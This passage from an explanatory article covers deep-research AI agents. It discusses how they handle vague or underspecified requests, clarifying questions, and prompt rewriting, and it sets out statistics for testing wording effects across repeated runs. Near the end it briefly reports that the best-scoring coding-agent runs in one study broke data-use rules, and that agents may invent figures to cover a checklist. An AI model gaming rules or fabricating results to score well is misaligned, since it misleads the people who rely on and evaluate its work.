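It isn't even clear which agent is strongest. In tests by Shao and colleagues, who used a different judge, DR Tulu beat Tongyi by 9 points on ResearchQA, but in this experiment Tongyi led by 5. GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools also beat DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench in their tests, whereas the newer GPT-5.4 did worse than DR Tulu in this experiment. The data can't support a general rule about strength and sensitivity, because they cover only three agents, whose ranking changes from one test to the next.

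### How the searches changed

The team also compared the trajectories, using several measures from earlier work. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.4 million queries that agents had sent to a shared search service. They used a language model to sort a large sample of the steps between consecutive queries into four types. The table gives their figures, with invented examples for the HIV request. The last column shows the average Jaccard similarity between the documents that the two queries returned.

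| Step | Example | Share of steps | Similarity of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to another facet of the topic | "HIV medicine couriers" → "HIV clinic closures 2020" | 37% | 0.07 |
| Near repetition | "HIV medicine couriers" → "couriers for HIV medicine" | 32% | 0.78 |
| Narrowing | "HIV medicine couriers" → "HIV medicine couriers Uganda" | 22% | 0.23 |
| Broadening | "HIV medicine couriers Uganda" → "HIV medicine couriers" | 9% | 0.23 |

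When Wen and colleagues removed all details, all three agents switched facets more often and narrowed their search less often. The first and last search queries of a run also differed more in meaning. The agents found more documents they hadn't already seen in the run, but they didn't use more words from the retrieved text in their searches. For DR Tulu and Tongyi, the share of new search words that had appeared in earlier results fell.

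These changes are probably linked. As the table shows, switching to another facet brings up almost entirely different documents, so an agent that switches more will find more new ones. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, 78% of the new words in a narrowing step had appeared in earlier results, compared with 70% in a switch. Replacing some narrowing with switching would therefore slightly lower the uptake of words from earlier results on its own.

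Low uptake also doesn't prove that an agent ignored what it read. The measure counts only exact matches, so if an agent reads about "couriers" and then searches for "delivery riders", that search doesn't count as uptake. Ning and colleagues had no data on whether the agents' answers were right and warn against treating these patterns as signs of better or worse research.

The experiment also traced each word in a search query to its source. When the request lacked its scope or all of its details, fewer of the words came from the request and more had no visible source. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training. But some shift would appear even if the agents' searches stayed the same, because a word removed from the request can no longer be traced to it. For example, an agent might search for "HIV home delivery Africa" in response to both the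 original HIV request and the one without a region. "Africa" would count as the user's word in the first case but have no visible source in the second.

### How often agents notice the gap

An agent that notices a missing detail can ask about it, or state an assumption and continue. GPT-5.4 mini labeled each response to an altered request by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table shows the results for requests with all details removed.

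| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
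| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents asked questions even less often when only the scope was missing, as in the official's case. GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of these runs on ResearchQA and never on the other two benchmarks. DR Tulu and Tongyi never asked.

A missing scope is hard to notice because the broader question still makes sense. Nothing in "home delivery of HIV medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic" suggests that the official has a region in mind. DR Tulu also has little opportunity to ask, since it can only think, use a tool, answer and cite, and would have to give a question in place of the report. Its developers also filtered the real user requests for its training by a language model's ratings from 1 to 5, which probably removed many vague ones.

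Wen and colleagues give no rates for the complete requests. DR Tulu stated assumptions in 38% of runs on DeepResearch Bench even when only preferences were missing, and it may do so almost as often when nothing is missing. They also don't explain how they scored a response that consisted only of a question. If they gave all of GPT-5.4's questions on ResearchQA a zero, they penalised the agent for asking, and its remaining reports averaged about 0.26 instead of 0.215.

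Tests with short, checkable answers also suggest that agents often miss gaps. *When Search Agents Should Ask* tests ten models on 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 deliberate ambiguities or factual errors. The models' F1 scores for detecting these gaps averaged 45%, ranging from 16% for Qwen3.6-Max to 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reminding the models that the question might be ambiguous raised the average to 65%. These gaps should be easier to notice than a missing region, because the researchers designed them so that a search would return several candidates or no valid result.

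*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions, each describing something obscure using only features it shares with something better known. The agents could search and ask yes-or-no questions, but GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered only 14% of the questions correctly. When the models received the missing details, the best score was 71.5%. Annotators had paraphrased each question and checked that the same candidates still fitted, to make sure that the problem was missing information and not phrasing. These results are for 2025 models, and the 14% doesn't measure how often agents noticed that details were missing, because an agent could notice this and still ask an unhelpful question.

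Stating an assumption did not appear to help in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In three of the four kinds of altered request, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more points than runs in which it noticed nothing. But agents probably state assumptions when a request is especially unclear, as the team also suggests, and runs on such requests would lose more points whatever the agent did. The comparison also pools all agents and benchmarks, although the share of runs with stated assumptions differs greatly between them.

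A fairer test would send the same vague requests to the same agent with and without an instruction to state its assumptions. The coverage score still wouldn't measure the reading time that a stated assumption can save. If the first line of a report says that it assumes the official means the United States, an official who meant another country can stop reading there.

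## Clarifying questions and prompt rewriting before the run

By the time the official sees that a report begins with the wrong assumption, they have already waited and paid for the run. Before starting the research, some products therefore have a model ask the user questions, rewrite the request in more detail, or propose a plan for the user to approve.

### Questions, a rewrite, then research

According to OpenAI's guidance for developers, ChatGPT first uses an intermediate model to ask about the user's preferences, goals and constraints, then uses an intermediate model to turn the request and answers into a longer prompt for the research model. The API skips both stages. OpenAI warns developers that its research models expect "fully-formed prompts up front" and won't fill in missing information, but it considers both stages unnecessary if the request is detailed enough.

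Developers can add the two stages themselves. OpenAI publishes sample instructions for them, which may differ from the ones ChatGPT uses. The table shows the main rewriting rules applied to the HIV request that doesn't name a region. The results are invented.

| Rule for the rewriting model | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Include every detail the user gave | The rewrite mentions home delivery, the pandemic and both of the official's questions |
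| List the attributes to consider | It adds cost and travel distance, which the official never mentioned |
| Mark necessary but unstated points as open | "I have no particular region in mind" |
| Don't invent missing details | It does not choose the United States |
| Ask for tables where they would help | It requests a table of programmes |
| For scientific topics, prefer original papers to surveys | It steers the research towards single trials and away from reviews |

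These rules stop the rewriting model from guessing a region, but they can't recover the one the official had in mind. They turn an oversight into a statement that any region will do, which leaves the research model with even less evidence that something is missing. The rule about attributes also conflicts with the rule against invention, because the rewriting model has to choose which attributes to list.

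OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* gives a longer example with four agents. One decides whether the request lacks context, another asks two or three questions if it does, a third writes the research instructions, and the last does the research. The sample code answers "No preference." to any question the developer hasn't prepared an answer for, and the example run has no prepared answers. If a developer kept this default and a question about the region went unanswered, the research model would be told that the official had no preference.

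### Approving a plan

According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, Gemini writes a research plan that the user can edit, and the research begins when the user clicks a button. Google says the API has an optional planning step, in which the user approves the plan in a separate message.

In *How Deep Research Works*, Sridhar and Selvan (2025), two members of Google's team, gave two reasons for this design. Users learn from the plan that they are starting something slower than a chat, and they can use it to steer the research. Sridhar and Selvan compared this to a good analyst explaining an approach before starting work.

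According to Anthropic, the user turns on research in Claude and asks a question, which Claude then researches on the web and in any connected sources, such as Gmail or Google Docs. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen as usually starting with several clarifying questions.

An agent can ask which region the user means only if it notices that the prompt doesn't name one, and agents rarely do. A plan lets the user notice instead. If the plan listed American pharmacy chains, for example, the official would see that the agent had assumed the wrong region. But a plan that says only "find programmes that delivered HIV medicines" looks right whichever region the agent later chooses. A plan also can't help a user who approves it without reading it.

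### How rewriting can hide a paraphrase or add a new wording

Rewriting could make a research agent less sensitive to paraphrases. Suppose the rewriting model turns both the original HIV request and its paraphrase into this:

> "I want a report on programmes in sub-Saharan Africa that delivered antiretroviral medicines to patients' homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each programme, give the share of patients who stayed on treatment."

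The research model would then receive the same text in both cases, so the official's choice of words could no longer affect the report. Rewriting would also remove typing errors and odd formatting. Framing is more likely to survive, because the rewriting model has to keep every detail the user gave. OpenAI's instructions also require the first person, so the model might write "I believe home delivery was clearly a success".

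However, the rewriting model may produce a different text each time. If the official sent the same request on Monday and Thursday, the rewritten prompt might include an instruction to consider cost on Monday but not on Thursday. The official would see the resulting differences between the reports as ordinary run-to-run variation, although the research model had received two different prompts.

Suppose half of the rewrites mention cost, and that 90% of the reports from those rewrites discuss cost, compared with 30% of the reports from the others. Overall, 60% of reports discuss cost, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference between the two kinds of rewrite accounts for 0.09 of this, and chance during the research accounts for the other 0.15, so more than a third of the variation would come from text that the official never saw.

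Both effects can occur together. Rewriting may reduce the difference between two of the user's wordings while making repeated runs of each less alike.

The closest measurement comes from *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had different language models answer the same clarifying questions and rewrite the same requests. The normalised text similarity between the rewrites was 0.71 to 0.80, so the choice of model noticeably changed the wording. Some of the difference may come from the models' answers, which also varied. The study didn't compare repeated rewrites by one model or rewrites of two paraphrases, so its figures don't measure how much a rewrite changes from run to run or with the phrasing of the request.

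### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model may not ask a clarifying question even when it can tell that a request is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is an example of the kind of ambiguity they studied, because the answer differs for each film version.

When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

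Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to mention their doubts because training rewards answers that people find useful. But the gap between how often models recognise ambiguity and how often they ask about it is partly misleading, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls almost everything ambiguous will recognise most of the truly ambiguous questions without understanding them. If it asked for clarification each time, it would often interrupt users for no reason.

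These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of them wrote research reports. The results still support a separate check before the run, like the one in OpenAI's four-agent example, in which a model is asked directly whether context is missing before it reads any pages that could make the request look answerable.

### How much a few questions restore

Huang and colleagues measured whether clarifying questions help an agent that searches the web. They took 518 requests based on real searches on Baidu, China's largest search engine, and removed details such as the time, the place or the criteria. They then tested seven models as questioners:

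1. The questioner saw only the vague request and asked one, two or three questions.
2. A simulated user saw the complete request and answered only from what it stated. If the complete request didn't contain the answer, the simulated user replied "unknown".
3. A rewriting model saw the vague request, the questions and the answers, but not the complete request. It wrote a new request without adding details of its own.
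4. A search agent called WebDancer researched the new request.

To score the results, the team had already run WebDancer once on each complete request and extracted a list of findings. Each finding had a weight from 1 to 3 for its importance. The score is the weighted share of these findings that the new answer contained:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of finding $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer fully covers the finding, 0.5 if it partly covers it, and 0 if it misses it.

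| Questions asked | Average score, lowest to highest model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | |
| One | 22.5 to 26.5 | 3.1 to 7.0 |
| Two | 25.6 to 27.1 | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Three | 26.2 to 28.3 | 6.8 to 8.9 |

Every model scored higher with one clarifying question than with the vague request alone, and higher still with two. The third question helped less. GPT-5.2 led with one and two questions, but its score fell slightly with three, and Baidu's own ERNIE-4.5 took the lead.

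Even the best result restored less than a third of the findings, but part of that shortfall comes from variation between runs. Research agents vary so much that a second run on the complete request would also have missed many findings from the first. Huang and colleagues don't report such a run. If it had scored 35, asking three questions would have closed more than half of the gap, and if it had scored 80, about 15%.

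The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. With the ERNIE model that judged the main results, a single GPT-5.2 question raised the score by 7.0 points. The gain was 2.1 points with a GPT model as the judge and 2.4 with a Claude model. The order of the systems compared stayed the same, as Huang and colleagues emphasise, but the gain shrank by about two thirds.

The rewriting model was also never tested without the questions and answers. Clearer wording might help the search agent even without new information, so the measured gains combine the effects of clarification and rewriting.

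### Why many questions got no answer

The simulated user answered "unknown" to 60% to 70% of single questions, depending on the model. For questions that asked only about the region, the share rose to 75% to 87%, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about location half of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting useful information from the user.

Their own figures only partly support this. With one question, Gemini got the fewest answers of any model but gained 6.4 points, about twice as much as Qwen. When GPT-5.2 asked three questions instead of two, the share of cases with no usable answer fell from 38% to 19%, but its score didn't rise. Which details the user supplies seems to matter more than how many.

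Real users would probably answer more of these questions than the simulated user did. If the complete request was about the best universities for AI, the simulated user had to reply "unknown" when the model asked about a region, but a real student would probably know whether studying abroad was an option. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for "unknown" answers can affect the results. A question about the region would be the right one to ask the official who forgot to write "in sub-Saharan Africa".

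### Questions before and during the run

An agent can also ask questions after it has started. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IDRBench* with seven models on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They shortened each request by 10% to 90% but kept the report that the benchmark paired with the full request. A language model that could see this report played the user and gave general guidance when the agent asked. The agent could pause for questions once while planning, three times while researching and once before writing.

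The score averages five measures of how closely the new report matches the paired one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 6.4 points higher when clarifying questions were allowed. Across the 700 combinations of model and task, the score rose in 74.4% of cases, fell in 19.9%, and changed by no more than half a point in the rest.

Models that asked more questions didn't always gain more. Grok 4.1 Fast paused about once per task and gained 8.0 points, while Qwen3-235B paused about three times and gained 5.7. The cost per report rose by less than 40 cents for five of the models and fell slightly for Qwen3-235B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it more than doubled, from $0.99 to $2.22.

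To find out when questions help most, Feng and colleagues limited them to one stage at a time on 30 of the tasks.

| Questions allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| While researching | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models, although it allowed only one pause and the research stage allowed three. Questions during planning produced about 90% of the full benefit for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so later questions were still useful for Gemini.

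The agents apparently ran each task only once with clarifying questions and once without. Some of the 19.9% of reports that got worse, and some of those that improved, would therefore have changed on a second run even without the questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the average gain, because all seven models improved on all five measures.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated user was given the report used for scoring. Its answers rarely copied the text, but a real user doesn't have a finished report to consult. In a small check, two people answered the questions for ten tasks, and the average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8. The simulated user's answers raised it to 78.4, so the human answers produced most of the same improvement.

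Fan and colleagues studied the clarifying questions that Qwen's product asks before it starts. They found that better questions were associated with better reports, based on ratings by people and a language model. They don't give the strength of the correlation or the number of cases. The better questions may not have caused the better reports, since a familiar topic could make it easier for the system to write both.

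### When a question is worth the time

A question pays for itself if the time it saves on average exceeds the time it takes:

$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

Here $c$ is the time needed to read and answer the question, $L$ is the time a misread request wastes, and $\Delta p$ is how much the question lowers the probability of a misreading.

Suppose a clarifying question takes the official 2 minutes, and a misread request wastes 45 minutes, 20 for the run and 25 for reading the report. The question is worth asking if it lowers the probability of a misreading by more than 2/45, or about 4.4 percentage points. If a misread chat request wastes only 1 minute, the question takes longer than the mistake it could prevent, so a chatbot can answer right away and let the user correct it.

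The table shows how the threshold changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Time spent on questions | Time wasted by a misreading | Required drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | 2 minutes | 1 minute | Impossible |
| One question, official reads the whole report | 2 minutes | 45 minutes | 4.4 points |
| One question, official notices after 5 minutes of reading | 2 minutes | 25 minutes | 8 points |
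| Three questions, official reads the whole report | 6 minutes | 45 minutes | 13.3 points |

If the official does other work during the run, they lose less by waiting, so the threshold rises. If they never notice the mistake and act on a report about the wrong region, the loss may be far greater than 45 minutes, which lowers the threshold.

Clarifying questions help little when a request is already clear. If an agent would misread only 3% of clear requests, asking a question cannot lower that rate by the 4.4 points needed to justify it. An agent that questions every user will therefore waste the time of people who wrote careful requests. Even when requests are vague, many questions get no useful answer. If only 35% of questions get one, each useful answer has to lower the probability of a misreading by almost 13 points to justify asking.

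### Gaps for search and gaps for the user

Questions can burden people who don't know the answer. An agent might ask the official whether to include "community ART groups", in which patients take turns collecting medicines for each other. An official who has never heard the term has to look it up or guess. A wrong guess may be worse than no answer, because the rewriting model will pass the guess on as a firm instruction.

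This is a good reason not to ask about things the agent could look up, but it doesn't apply to what the official wants. A practical test is whether any web page could contain the missing information.

| Missing information | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Other names for home delivery in the medical literature | Search |
| When clinics in each country restricted access | Search |
| The region the official is responsible for | The user |
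| Whether the report is for a budget decision | The user |
| What counts as staying on treatment | Search can find the definitions in use, and the user can choose one |

In Su and Cardie's experiment, relevant passages raised the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The passages seem to have supplied missing knowledge but couldn't clarify what the user meant.

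An agent with access to private files may be able to infer an answer instead of asking for it. If the official has connected an email account, the agent may find messages about clinics in Malawi and infer the region from them. But the official may want this report to cover the neighbouring countries. The agent could state its inference in the plan, where the official can correct it in a few seconds.

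Some gaps only become clear after a search. The agent may not know that studies define "staying on treatment" differently until it has read several of them. Some count patients who collected their medicines, while others test whether the virus remains suppressed. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent should sometimes search first when a clarifying question is unlikely to get a useful answer. After a few searches, it could ask the official to choose between these two definitions instead of asking an abstract question about outcomes.

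But the official may no longer be there to answer. Sridhar and Selvan expected users to submit a task, walk away and return when notified. If the agent waits for a reply, a question that takes 2 minutes to answer could delay the report by hours. When the prompt leaves out something like the definition of staying on treatment, the agent could instead continue and report both measures wherever the studies provide them.

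## Testing a request when each run is slow and costly

Suppose the official wants to know whether adding "Home delivery of HIV medicines was clearly a success" changes the report. One report with the sentence and one without it can't answer this, because two reports on the same wording also differ. A fair test has five steps:

1. Choose what to compare, such as the report's conclusion, before starting any run.
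2. Write the variants and ask another person whether they request the same thing.
3. Run each wording several times.
4. Mix the wordings in time instead of finishing one before starting the next.
5. Check whether reports on different wordings disagree more than reports on the same wording.

### Why one run of each wording is not enough

Suppose the official scores each report from 0 to 100 by how much of a checklist it covers, and the scores for one wording have a standard deviation of 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 9 × √2, or about 12.7 points. If the scores are normally distributed, two reports on exactly the same request will differ by ten points or more 43% of the time. A ten-point gap between one report on the original request and one on the framed request is therefore almost no evidence about the framing's effect.

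Coding agents vary in a similar way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automatic tests. They estimate that one of the agents would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On about 37% of the problems, it would succeed in some of five identical attempts and fail in others.

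A single run can also make an agent appear to have a particular strength. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, ran nine agents once on each of 80 problems, then ran four of them again. When two of the cheaper agents had solved a problem the first time, they solved it again in 70% of further runs. In the single runs, each agent appeared unusually good at some problems and unusually bad at others. For the two cheaper agents, the variance between repeated runs was 63% as large as this apparent pattern, and for the two leading agents it was larger than the pattern. Someone who tries each wording once on several questions could likewise conclude wrongly that a certain wording suits a certain question.

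### Choosing what to compare

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ResearchRubrics* that research reports are hard to evaluate because they are long and diverse. No single measure captures every possible change, so the best one depends on what the official wants to know.

| Outcome | Example for the HIV request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Success", "mixed" or "failure" | Each report gives only one label, so the test needs many runs |
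| Ranking | Programmes in order of patient retention | Two reports may rank different programmes |
| Number | Share of patients still on treatment after a year | Reports may define "on treatment" differently |
| Findings | All the factual claims in the report | Large run-to-run variation can hide one important change |
| Rubric coverage | How many of ten required points the report covers | The result depends on the rubric and on whoever applies it |

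To test the sentence about success, the official should compare the reports' conclusions, because an opinion would do the most harm there. Rubric coverage is better for testing whether leaving out the region matters, provided the official scores every report against the same list of points about sub-Saharan Africa.

Overlap in citations is a poor measure for an open-ended request. The citations in Pykälä and Kaski's ten reports already had a total variance of about 0.98 out of a possible 1, so a change in wording could add at most about 0.02, which a few runs would never detect. The official could instead measure the share of each report's citations that are journal articles, since that share can stay stable even when the articles differ.

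Choosing the outcome in advance also matters. If the official compares 20 separate findings and treats any difference with a p-value below 0.05 as real, about one will appear real by chance even if the wording has no effect.

### Writing the variants and ordering the runs

The official should test framing by adding the sentence and leaving the rest of the request unchanged. For a paraphrase, another person should confirm that no report could satisfy one wording and fail the other.

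A model can help check whether two requests are paraphrases. When Wen and colleagues prepared their vague requests, they had a model answer three yes-or-no questions about each original: whether it states preferences such as format or audience, whether it contains proper nouns, and whether it restricts the problem to a scenario, field, period or place. If two intended paraphrases get different answers, one has probably lost a detail. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the requests match. The model would answer yes to the last question for both "Africa" and "sub-Saharan Africa", so a person still has to notice the difference.

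The order of the runs matters because hosted systems can change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran two models from the same family through a hosted service, the smaller one a day before the larger. The larger model did better, but they could not rule out that the service had changed overnight. They consider this unlikely because an earlier comparison with overlapping runs had found a similar gain.

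Partway through the repeated runs in *Unsatz*, the accounts ran out of credit, and 34 of 80 runs had to move to a different provider. If the official had done all the original runs before such a switch and all the framed ones after it, differences caused by the switch could look like an effect of the framing.

Shuffling the order of all the runs protects against this. If the product allows it, starting them all at once is even better. The official should also use the same model and settings for every run, and decide beforehand how to count runs that fail or return only a question.

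### Comparing distances with a permutation test

With three original and three framed reports, there are 15 pairs. Six pairs share a wording and nine do not. The official calculates how much the reports in each pair disagree, then subtracts the average for pairs with the same wording from the average for pairs with different wordings:

$$D = \bar{d}_{\text{between}} - \bar{d}_{\text{within}}$$

If the framing has no effect, $D$ should be close to 0. A permutation test checks whether the observed $D$ is larger than chance would produce. The test works because, without an effect, the labels "original" and "framed" are arbitrary, so every division of the six reports into two groups of three is equally likely.

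Suppose every pair of reports with the same wording disagrees by 0.80 and every pair with different wordings by 0.85, so $D$ is 0.05. The official then swaps the labels of one original report and one framed report. Of the six pairs within the new groups, two disagree by 0.80 and four by 0.85, an average of 0.833. The nine pairs between the groups average 0.828, so $D$ falls to about −0.006. All nine possible swaps of this kind give the same result.

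Together with the real division, this makes ten distinct ways to split the reports. The real one has the largest $D$, so the p-value is 1/10, or 0.10. The official could not have obtained a smaller value from six reports, however large the effect. For $n$ runs of each wording, the number of distinct splits is

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{2n}{n}$$

The table adds the approximate cost on Google's standard agent.

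| Runs per wording | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | $6 to $18 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 | $8 to $24 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 | $10 to $30 |

A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore requires at least four runs of each wording, and four are enough only if the two groups' results do not overlap. Suppose all four framed reports conclude "success", while two of the original reports conclude "success" and two "mixed". Of the 35 ways to split the eight reports into two groups of four, 15 put both "mixed" reports in the same group, so the p-value is 15/35, or 0.43.

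The sentence may still have had an effect. If it raises the share of "success" from half of the reports to all of them, that is a large change, but four runs are too few to detect it reliably. With ten runs of each wording and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.03. Those 20 runs would cost $20 to $60 and take almost seven hours one after another.

The official should also set the number of runs in advance, because recalculating the p-value after each run and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 would produce false positives far more often than 5% of the time.

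### How to divide twelve runs

The permutation test compares two particular wordings. Colleagues will phrase the same question in many ways, so the best estimate of how well an agent handles the question in general is an average over several wordings.

Assume that the average scores for different wordings have a standard deviation of 6 points, and that repeated runs of one wording have a standard deviation of 9 points. These values are invented, since nobody has published them for research agents. If the official tries $P$ wordings and divides $N$ runs equally among them, the variance of the overall average is

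$$\text{Var} = \frac{36}{P} + \frac{81}{N}$$

The first term shrinks only with more wordings, and the second only with more runs. The table shows the standard error (the square root of this variance) for 12 runs.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error | Can separate wording from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3.1 points | No |
| 6 | 2 | 3.6 points | Yes, roughly |
| 4 | 3 | 4.0 points | Yes, roughly |
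| 1 | 12 | 6.5 points | No |

Running a single wording 12 times is the worst option here because that wording may be unusually good or bad. This option can still look the most precise, since the average for that wording has a standard error of only 2.6 points.

Running twelve wordings once each gives the most precise overall average, but the official can't tell how much of the variation in scores comes from wording and how much from chance. The scores would have a variance of about 117, with 36 from wording and 81 from chance. The official would see the same spread if wording had no effect and repeated runs varied by 10.8 points instead of 9. With two runs of each of six wordings, the differences within each pair show how much the agent varies by chance, although an estimate based on six pairs is still rough. The standard error of the overall average is only about half a point larger than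 with 12 single runs.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for benchmarks, with questions in place of wordings. For a fixed number of runs, they recommend using more questions and running each one fewer times. In their example, the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs of the same question. With 400 runs in total, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

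They also recommend a measure called the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated runs of one item. If the items are the official's wordings, the assumed values give 36/117, or 0.31, so less than a third of the variance in a set of single runs would come from the wording.

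Mustahsan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini deep research eight times on each question. The intraclass correlation was 0.62 on GAIA's 165 questions and 0.66 on 100 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining several documents. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that, of two runs on the same question, one would be right and the other wrong for roughly a fifth of GAIA questions and an eighth of FRAMES questions. These correlations describe differences in difficulty between questions, not between wordings of the same question.

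The general setup also stopped any run after 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. If this limit applied to the deep research model, whose runs can take tens of minutes, the setup would have marked some questions wrong on every run, making the agent look more consistent than it is.

The correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on easier tasks and about 32 on the hardest ones. Some of the earlier change comes from the formula used, which, when there are few runs, counts part of the chance variation as a difference between questions. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the correlation fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. By a rough calculation, the formula alone would cause nearly all of this drop. A standard correction would therefore give a usable, though still imprecise, estimate from fewer runs.

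### How many runs other experiments needed

A common approximation gives the number of runs needed for each of two wordings:

$$n \approx \frac{16\, s^2}{g^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between repeated runs and $g$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many runs, a real difference of that size will be statistically significant about 80% of the time. If $s$ is 9 points, the official needs about 36 runs of each wording to detect a difference of 6 points, and 13 to detect one of 10. For a difference of 20 points, the formula gives three or four runs, but it is unreliable for such small numbers.

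Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a coding agent needs about nine runs to show an improvement of 2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 to show an improvement of 1 point. Each run covers all 500 problems, so nine runs require 4,500 attempts for each agent. Averaging over 500 problems had already reduced the standard deviation to 1.5 points. The same variability corresponds to about 34 points for a single problem.

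Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, which is closer to the official's situation. A coding agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and a score between 0 and 1 measured how well the program ranked late flights above punctual ones. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while repeated runs of one combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107.

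In comparisons of two agents on the same model, with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. The 52 runs were the study's choice, not a general requirement. By the formula above, detecting the gain from the larger model would have taken about 21 runs of each model, and detecting the largest gaps between agents on the same model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each agent. If a paraphrase has a similarly small effect, testing it would cost more than most users would want to spend.

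Published comparisons often rely on far fewer runs. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of agent and model on 107 planning and scheduling problems, but ran only one combination more than once.

The number of runs needed also depends on the task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes four runs of one agent on each of six scientific machine-learning problems. Results were stable where the improvement came from routine engineering. On one problem, most of the gain depended on an unusual reformulation of the goal, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. Similarly, if the official's report depends on whether the agent finds one important trial, scores may fall into two groups. The official should therefore start with a few runs of the original request to estimate the variation, though a standard deviation based on three or four runs can easily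 be half the true value.

Someone who needs one good report, rather than to find out which wording is better, can run the request several times and keep the best result. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best valid result of three attempts improved the typical score by 0.0081, about three quarters of the standard deviation. This worked because the team could compare the attempts on labelled data, which ranked them almost perfectly. The official would have to judge the reports by reading them.

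The study also found that choosing the highest score is risky. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the best scores, broke the rules about which data the program could use. A research report might likewise cover every point on a checklist because the agent invented two of the figures, so the official should check the sources before comparing scores.

### Variation that comes from the grader

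If a language model scores the reports, it can give the same report different scores. The official's 9 points of variation between runs would include this noise.

This noise can be large. In an experiment in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), a model summarised different subsets of five reviews, and a model then scored the summaries. When both steps were repeated three times, 47% of the variance came from scoring and 53% from writing the summaries. Research reports are much harder to write than summaries of a few reviews, so the agent would probably account for a larger share of the variance in the official's test.

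Grading a report again costs much less than producing another one. Suppose half of the official's variance of 81 comes from the grader. Grading every report three times and averaging the scores would reduce the variance to 40.5 + 13.5 = 54. The official would then need 24 runs of each wording instead of 36 to detect a difference of 6 points. Twelve grades of four reports still count as only four runs, so a permutation test must keep each report's grades together.

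Averaging scores doesn't remove a grader's consistent preference. If the grader gives higher scores to confident conclusions and the framing makes the agent sound more confident, the framed reports will score higher every time, even if they are no better. The official can reduce this risk by hiding from the grader which wording produced each report, having the reports graded in random order and checking the scores with a second model. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with clarifying questions, replacing the grader reduced the measured gain by about two thirds.

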